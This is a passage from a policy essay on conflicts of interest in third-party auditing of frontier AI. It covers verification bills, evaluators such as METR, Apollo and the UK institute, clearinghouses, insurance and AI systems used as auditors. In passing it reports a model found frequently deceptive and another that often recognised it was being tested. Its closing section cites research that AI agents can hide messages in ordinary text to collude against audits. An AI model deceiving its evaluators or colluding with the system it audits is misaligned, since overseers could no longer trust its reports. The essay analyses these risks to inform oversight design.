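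The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO more when it has more clients. Suppose all clients are equally valuable, an honest but harsh report loses the client concerned, and exposure of a false report loses the IVO its licence and therefore all its clients. An IVO with five clients then gains from a false report only if the chance of exposure is below one in five, while an IVO with two clients gains if the chance is below one in two. With just one client, the threat of revocation doesn't deter a false report, because an honest report would lose the IVO its only client anyway. Few developers would count as very large, so an IVO could easily have only one client.

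Other penalties are weak. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything important, but its verification section sets fines only for developers, up to $1 million per violation per day. It also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but protection this broad removes much of what might deter a false report.

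The government could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This could work like Gujarat's backchecks, although the bill doesn't say that a different IVO must do the extra assessment. An IVO would also recommend fixes and then give an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate, so over time it would assess safeguards it had helped design.

The bill has changed since July. On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a summary of the updated version. The revised bill still relies on IVOs, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It sets no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

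Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies, so the developer would neither choose nor pay them. Government evaluators can still hope for a job with the companies they inspect, as the PCAOB employee who leaked inspection lists to KPMG did. None of the three proposals is law.

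### State and European rules

In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which goes further than California's and New York's laws on the same kinds of model. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the main difference is that SB 315 requires independent third-party audits.

California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers have to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. A company that used very little outside help can comply by saying so. The law has no conflict-of-interest rule for the evaluators. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, after amendments agreed when the governor signed it.

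Another California bill, SB 813, which failed, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects the IVO. Protecting the developer would have made a favourable report much more valuable. In the terms of the running example, it would have raised the stake and therefore the bribe a developer could afford.

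In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code asks for independent outside evaluators to test models that could pose the most serious risks, but the company appoints the evaluators. The code makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has searched and found no qualified evaluator.

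The AI Act itself contains a stronger check. The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and these experts must be independent of every AI provider. The company does not choose its evaluator, but these evaluations are at the Commission's discretion rather than regular. Experts with the necessary skills and no ties to any provider may also be hard to find.

### Who tests the models now

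Today's evaluators differ widely in who funds them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. Most of its funding comes from donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. METR has not charged companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

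An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR's work is valuable partly because it can test models before their public release, and the companies decide whether to give it that access. Permanently losing early access could harm an evaluator as much as losing a paying client.

Companies also influence how long auditors can test a model and what they can publish. In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort might reveal greater abilities. Before METR published its report on GPT-5 that August, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it because it drew on confidential information. METR disclosed this and said that no other report on its website had needed such approval, but readers cannot tell whether the review changed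 the report.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR and used to work at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that nobody should regard METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its evaluations of those models were informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people or secretly pursue goals of their own. It has examined unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it also worked with OpenAI on a method for training models not to scheme. Such joint research gives an evaluator knowledge it could hardly get otherwise. But if Apollo later tests a model trained with the method, it will have a professional interest in a good result.

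Apollo also has an indirect financial tie to Anthropic. One of Apollo's early funders was the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This seems a weak reason to doubt Apollo's reports, since a foundation with many grants gains little from one lenient evaluation. However, financial auditors have to disclose or avoid much smaller connections.

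The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it with about £66 million a year. It does not depend on AI companies for money, but it needs their cooperation because it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the institute early access, five months after they agreed to government testing at a summit.

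The institute recruited its chief scientist from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI. People with such experience know where to look for problems, and there may be few other places to recruit them. Moves from the institute to AI companies are more troubling in theory, since a company can reward leniency with a job. In the best-known case, Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said the pay would go to charity. There is no sign that this affected any of the institute's reports.

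The government also has its own interests. The department that runs the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 about using their technology in public services and, in OpenAI's case, possible investment in British infrastructure. A very harsh report might embarrass a minister who had just announced such a partnership. Although the institute does not depend on fees from the companies, its principal, the government, may sometimes prefer a gentle report.

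Commercial assessors are closest to ordinary auditors. Desai runs one of them, Schellman. In January 2025, Anthropic named Schellman as the firm that had certified its AI management system under the international standard ISO 42001. Such certificates require regular follow-up audits, which bring the assessor further fees. The audits examine how a company manages AI more than what a particular model can do.

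Desai replies to doubts about commercial assessors by pointing to the rules on competence and independence that accounting and cybersecurity firms have developed over decades. Those rules have value, but Schellman would also benefit if companies could hire only accredited assessors. Desai accepts that neither technical testers nor assurance firms are automatically qualified for the whole job. Desai also worries that customers may take a favourable report on a few safeguards as an endorsement of the entire system.

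Accountants and technical testers have started to combine their services. Desai describes a new offering that pairs a standard examination of a company's security controls with a certificate for AI agents, including quarterly retests. Retesting helps to keep up with changes in the agents, but if the same assessor does every retest, it also has more fees to lose if the client leaves.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and a large group of colleagues reviewed existing outside assessments in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that leading AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers, makers of consumer products or companies that publish accounts. A major reason is that much of the relevant information is confidential. Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, which promotes audits but doesn't perform them, has accepted donations from non-executive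 employees of AI companies.

### What each tie could become

All these ties have legitimate uses. The table shows the kind of side payment each could become if a company wanted to influence an evaluator.

| Tie | Example | Possible side payment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated paid certification | Schellman and Anthropic | Renewed fees |
| Free model access and computing credits | METR | Continued access, or credits worth money |
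| Joint research | Apollo and OpenAI | Further projects and publications |
| Shared pool of staff | UK AI Security Institute, METR | Later jobs |
| Government partnerships | UK AI Security Institute | Investment or other benefits for the evaluator's principal |

Access is probably the most important of these at present. Donations or taxes can replace fees, as they do for METR and the British institute, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. A company can also easily hide its reasons for withdrawing access by citing a lack of time or security concerns. It may not need to threaten evaluators with losing access at all. If it works with several and invites back those that cause the least trouble, the field will become more lenient, as a market does when clients shop for auditors.

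Conflicts of interest like these exist whether or not anyone acts on them. There seems to be no documented case of an outside AI evaluator knowingly filing a false report to please a developer.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. A public controversy followed when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's support until around the time of the announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results.

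Concealing the money was a serious failure, but it didn't lead to a favourable report. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, which shows that it was willing to publish an unflattering result about a company that had given it money. The result doesn't prove that the earlier, higher score was false, because the released model differed from the announced one and the tests used different amounts of computing.

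In another example, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, after finding that it was frequently deceptive. Anthropic published this advice in its May 2025 report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem in the final version. In 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised so often that it was being tested that Apollo could learn little without much more work. An evaluator that only wanted to please its client could have reported that it had found nothing alarming.

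These cases count in the evaluators' favour, but they come from a biased sample. Outsiders mostly see the reports that a developer agreed to publish, and a developer that publishes criticism is probably less likely to punish it. The lack of proven corruption is also weak evidence of independence. In Gujarat, only backchecks revealed the scale of the false readings. Outside AI evaluations are rarely backchecked, since a second team would need access to the same unreleased model, often within a few weeks.

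Honest error would also be hard to distinguish from leniency. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure reliably what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An evaluator that misses a dangerous ability can therefore nearly always blame the test. A log of a model breaking into a computer is hard information, at least for anyone who can run the model again, but a finding that the model's safeguards are good enough is an opinion, and under the accord the company chooses the evaluator who gives it.

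## Which safeguards would make AI auditors harder to capture?

How much protection an auditor needs depends on what the audited company could lose. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its November securities filing, or about $1.3 billion a week. A one-week halt in sales would cost the company at most that much, since some customers would wait and some of its costs would fall. (A longer halt could also drive customers away for good.)

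Audit fees are far smaller than this. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's five-year minimum is therefore less than one week of its revenue.

Rewards alone can't make collusion unprofitable at this scale. In the running example, the inspector needed a reward of 65 when the inspectee had 100 at stake. At that ratio, the reward here would be hundreds of millions of dollars, which no regulator will pay an auditor for an adverse finding. Even the secret-card scheme, with four people who all have to keep quiet, would cost a quarter of the stake, or about $325 million.

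The alternative is to raise the chance of exposure or the penalties for it. Suppose an auditor finds a fault that would stop all sales for a week, and agrees with the company to hide it. If someone uncovers the deal, sales stop anyway and the auditor and company also pay penalties. If the stake (the value of avoiding the halt) is *F* and the penalties total *T*, the deal stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches *F*/(*F* + *T*). The last column covers a smaller stake, a week's delay to one model that brings in a tenth of the company's sales.

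| Total penalties if the deal comes to light | Exposure needed, all sales ($1.3 billion) | Exposure needed, one model ($130 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 96% | 72% |
| $365 million | 78% | 26% |
| $1.3 billion | 50% | 9% |
| $11.7 billion | 10% | 1% |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $365 million on a developer for one violation lasting a year. Few specialist AI evaluators could pay even $50 million, so most of the penalty has to fall on the developer. A working paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) also argues against strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for private firms that check compliance with AI rules, and argues for rules on their transparency and internal governance instead.

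No US federal law yet makes a company stop selling a model that fails an audit, so companies now risk mostly delay and bad publicity. If a law gives audits more force, companies will have more reason to corrupt the auditors.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI. Anthropic regards that experience as useful for judging how its models behave in practice, but it also gives Accenture business interests that a harsh report could hurt.

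On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators inside AI companies to have no other significant business with those companies, and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The Accenture arrangement does not seem to meet the first condition, and Anthropic has not explained how it would meet the second.

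The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the developer, choose the auditor. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and pay them from a fee that AI companies opt into. This proposal has better evidence behind it than most ideas in AI auditing. Random assignment and central payment were two of the four changes that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more accurate, and Italy's municipal audits suggest that assignment helps even when the client still pays.

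The main weakness is that the fee is opt-in. Companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join, and any member can pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to leave. If six companies paid equal shares, one departure after a harsh report would cut the clearinghouse's income by a sixth. A compulsory levy would solve this, and it could be very small. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $17 million, about as much as METR received in 2024 through the Audacious Project.

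The clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral oversight by independent agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the work under federal supervision. This is a fair reason not to rely on an agency's own staff, but a federal body would still assign the auditors. At Madagascar's main port, the people who ran a supposedly random assignment were in a position to manipulate it.

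An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a similar pooled industry fund with an independent manager, which would reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The fund would define who qualifies as an independent assessor. The article also proposes a four-eyes rule, under which a second person has to approve important decisions.

Assignment works only if there are enough auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. With four qualified auditors and a new draw every year, each company would get the same auditor again a quarter of the time, which was enough to sustain collusion in the earlier rotation example. Politics could shrink the pool further. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports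 attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues would also adapt several rules from financial auditing. Auditors would publish their financial ties to developers and keep consulting separate from auditing. Staff would have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for an auditor who accepts weaker terms.

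Disclosure is easy, and it would have prevented much of the controversy over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. But it only helps readers discount a biased report and doesn't change the auditor's incentives.

The other rules are harder to apply in such a small field. Elsewhere, regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, all paying equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors will need other kinds of clients. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. As a compromise, they would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. They admit that this person could be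 the leader in name only, and suggest requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings.

They also see the auditee-pays model as a problem to fix before the field grows much larger, and list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding. They recommend none of these because the evidence is thin, but want progress by the end of 2026. Under the accord, companies will instead hire their own auditors by 31 December.

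### An auditor of auditors

Somebody has to check whether auditors' reports are true, no matter who pays for the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

Having a second team repeat the audit would be a stronger check than the PCAOB's usual review of the auditor's files. KPMG's British staff deceived inspectors with documents made up for the inspection. A second team that tests the AI model itself does not have to trust the first team's documents.

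Having a second team repeat some assessments would also be practical, because there are so few companies to audit. If six developers each had two assessments a year, the second team could repeat half of them by doing six. If that team always recognised a false report, the chance of exposure would be 50%, which corresponds to penalties of $1.3 billion in the table. By comparison, the average Big Four client's chance of a PCAOB inspection was at most about 9%.

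But the second team would come from the same few hundred people and may hope to work for the first team's employer. The nonprofit's own staff might also leak its inspection plans, as happened at the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues would protect the nonprofit from capture by giving many of its board seats to people from outside both the AI and audit industries, drawing on several sources of money, and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members. They would also enlarge the pool of auditors by training academics to do the work part-time. These measures are sensible, though the US government may not want other governments choosing who oversees American auditors.

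Soft information is harder to deal with. If the first team judges a model's safeguards adequate and the second disagrees, both may be honest. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The oversight body would then know how much honest disagreement to expect, and could investigate an auditor whose disagreements nearly always favour the client, especially when much is at stake.

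Auditors can also make their judgements harder to influence by preregistering their questions, measurements and pass marks, which means recording them before seeing any results. An auditor who has written that a model fails if it completes three of ten dangerous tasks can't quietly raise the limit to five afterwards. The developer could still press for a generous limit at the start, but the oversight body could see that limit and compare it with the ones other auditors use.

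### Mandatory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety to decide what to charge, and would lose money if it was too lenient. The paper cites car insurers, which have paid for safety training, tracked how people drive and invested in better headlights because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

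Suppose an insurer makes $20 million a year in profit from insuring a developer against up to $5 billion in damage. A hidden flaw that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point would cost the insurer an average of $50 million a year, so it has good reason to find the flaw and raise the premium. No other payer in the auditee-pays debate has such a direct interest in an accurate audit.

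But the insurer doesn't pay for damage above the policy limit. Suppose the disaster would do $500 billion of damage, and the flaw raises its chance by only 0.2 percentage points. The insurer's average cost is then $10 million, which it may accept to keep a client worth $20 million. The average cost to everyone else is $990 million. Insurance therefore protects better against moderate accidents than against the catastrophes that worry people most about advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect it to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the highly uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

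Insurers may also be unable to price the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers that can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security and had learned to charge for the risk without doing much to reduce it.

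*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the US government, which already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, could run the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would at least produce estimates to debate. But the prices would still be soft information, because they would depend heavily on who imagined the disaster.

Insurance also depends on courts making developers pay for harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but expects conflict over who pays. If developers can pass liability to their customers, their own insurers will have less reason to check them.

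*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, and its members would review each other's incidents. Dattani co-founded an AI insurance company and so has a business interest in the subject. Because the members would pay for each other's accidents, they would have a better reason to be strict than the American audit firms that once reviewed each other. As competitors, they might also be glad to find fault with a rival, but as an industry they would share an interest in keeping standards affordable.

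### Competing verifiers

Under most IVO proposals, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to check whether developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who helped develop the idea in *Regulatory Markets*, would require developers to buy oversight from one of these bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make certification voluntary and protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court but not shield them completely.

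The case for IVOs is that they would know the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster. Competition would reward the ones that find cheaper and better tests. This argument is plausible, since rules that take years to write will not suit models that change every few months.

Competition for clients can also reward leniency, as it did among New York's emissions-testing garages. A licence gives an independent verification organisation (IVO) something to lose, but only if the government can tell when a certificate is wrong. Protecting certified developers from lawsuits, as in California's SB 813, would make a certificate worth more to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

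The FRONTIER Act would let a developer pick its IVO, whereas aircraft makers and drug companies answer to public regulators they can't choose. This difference weakens the analogy that supporters of IVOs draw in Fortune (2026), where they argue that aircraft makers don't get the only say on whether a plane can fly and drug companies don't decide whether their trials are good enough.

Fathom has partly conceded the point. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many, and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks on catastrophic risks. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* adds that only the government can set minimum rules for everyone. A mandatory IVO assigned by the government would be much closer to the clearinghouse than to a market.

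### Public auditors

The government could also do the most sensitive checks itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could be severe, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. The paper therefore proposes that public auditors run safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would check governance and security, and run tests that only involve sending a model questions and reading its answers.

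A public auditor doesn't need to win clients, and can more easily get security clearances and legal powers of access. But Stein and colleagues' comparison shows how governments have divided the work and doesn't establish which division produces more accurate audits. They acknowledge this, and assume that a system works well when it suits the risks of its industry.

One estimate is that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public auditors, as in nuclear safety. Their salaries would be affordable. Paying 300 people $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, less than Anthropic's daily revenue. But governments rarely pay that much, and an auditor on ordinary public pay has more to gain from a later job with an AI company.

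Stein and colleagues reply that public bodies can build expertise when voters care enough about an industry's risks, and that public scrutiny makes them more independent. Both arguments seem reasonable for AI in 2026, but a public auditor would lose much of the benefit of scrutiny if the public couldn't learn what it found.

### Access and changing models

A developer can weaken most of these arrangements by withholding access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already can. The refusal would then count against the company without the auditor having to prove the motive for it.

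The AI Evaluator Forum asks for access equal to that of a company's most trusted employees, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators would be harder to mislead because they could watch decisions as they happened. But they would also share offices with the people they assess, perhaps for years. The foremen Tirole describes mostly sided with the workers they supervised, and embedded evaluators could come to side with a company's staff without anyone paying them. Rotating evaluators would help, but there are few replacements. The Forum also wants several organisations inside each company, free to publish their disagreements, so one friendly evaluator would have less influence.

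Auditors can test the public product through ordinary accounts without asking the company for access. The company can't give testers special treatment if it doesn't know who they are, so this is also a good way to check protections against misuse. Such tests may break a company's terms of use, and Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who carry them out in good faith. But the tests can't reveal anything about unreleased models.

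Models also change after the audit, so even an honest report may soon be wrong. If a company updates its model every month and has two audits a year, auditors examine at most two of the 12 versions. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Brundage and colleagues would make each certificate name the model version and safety settings it covers, and expire automatically when either changes in an important way. Automated tools would monitor the fastest-changing parts of a system, while auditors would review slower-changing ones, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Automatic expiry takes some discretion away from an auditor who might otherwise let an old certificate stand. Someone still has to decide which changes are important, and experts have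 not agreed how.

### AI systems as auditors

Using AI for part of the work could ease the shortage of auditors and allow constant monitoring. But the AI auditor may miss the same faults as the AI it is checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, work out how much this matters.

Suppose each system misses a given fault with probability 0.1. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

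0.01 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

With a correlation of 0.5, both systems miss the fault 5.5% of the time. The second system then catches only 45% of the faults that the first one missed, instead of 90%.

Adding more copies of the same auditor hardly helps. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, some faults are invisible to every system built from the same parts. With the numbers above, these make up about 5.3% of all faults, so a third system reduces the share that goes undetected from 5.5% to 5.3%, and a hundred more would not reduce it further. One independent auditor would help more than all of these copies. The 5.3% is an upper estimate, because different patterns of misses can produce the same correlation.

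Buying AI systems from different companies helps less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing, so the figure may not apply to auditors. For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer either a human who repeats the check or a simple program that follows fixed rules, such as one that matches invoices to orders.

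Under one proposal, an audit is graded from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade counts for the whole audit. An auditor appointed by a regulator therefore still gets a 0 if it uses the developer's own model to read the developer's own account of events. In the proposal's worked example, an internal team using the same family of model finds and reports about 6% of the faults that the first system missed and the available records could reveal. An outside firm with different technology and tamper-proof records reports between 77% and 90%. These figures follow from assumptions chosen for illustration, and the proposal does not test them on real audits.

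Unlike collusion, a shared blind spot involves no deal or side payment, so higher pay, heavier penalties and a cooling-off period would not fix it. Neither would replacing the auditor with another copy of the same system. The remedy is to use different technology, but that would not stop an auditor's managers from suppressing a finding to keep a client.

Planted faults can help distinguish an AI auditor's blind spot from deliberate concealment. An auditor with a blind spot should miss the same kind of fault regardless of whose model it is checking or how much depends on the result. If it finds the planted faults but real ones keep disappearing from reports on an important client, someone is probably hiding them.

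AI systems might also collude without humans. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research showing that AI agents can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, so an AI auditor and the system it is checking could secretly agree to suppress a finding. Using different vendors and separate software tools removes the most obvious channels for this, but in their model some of the coordination still escapes detection.
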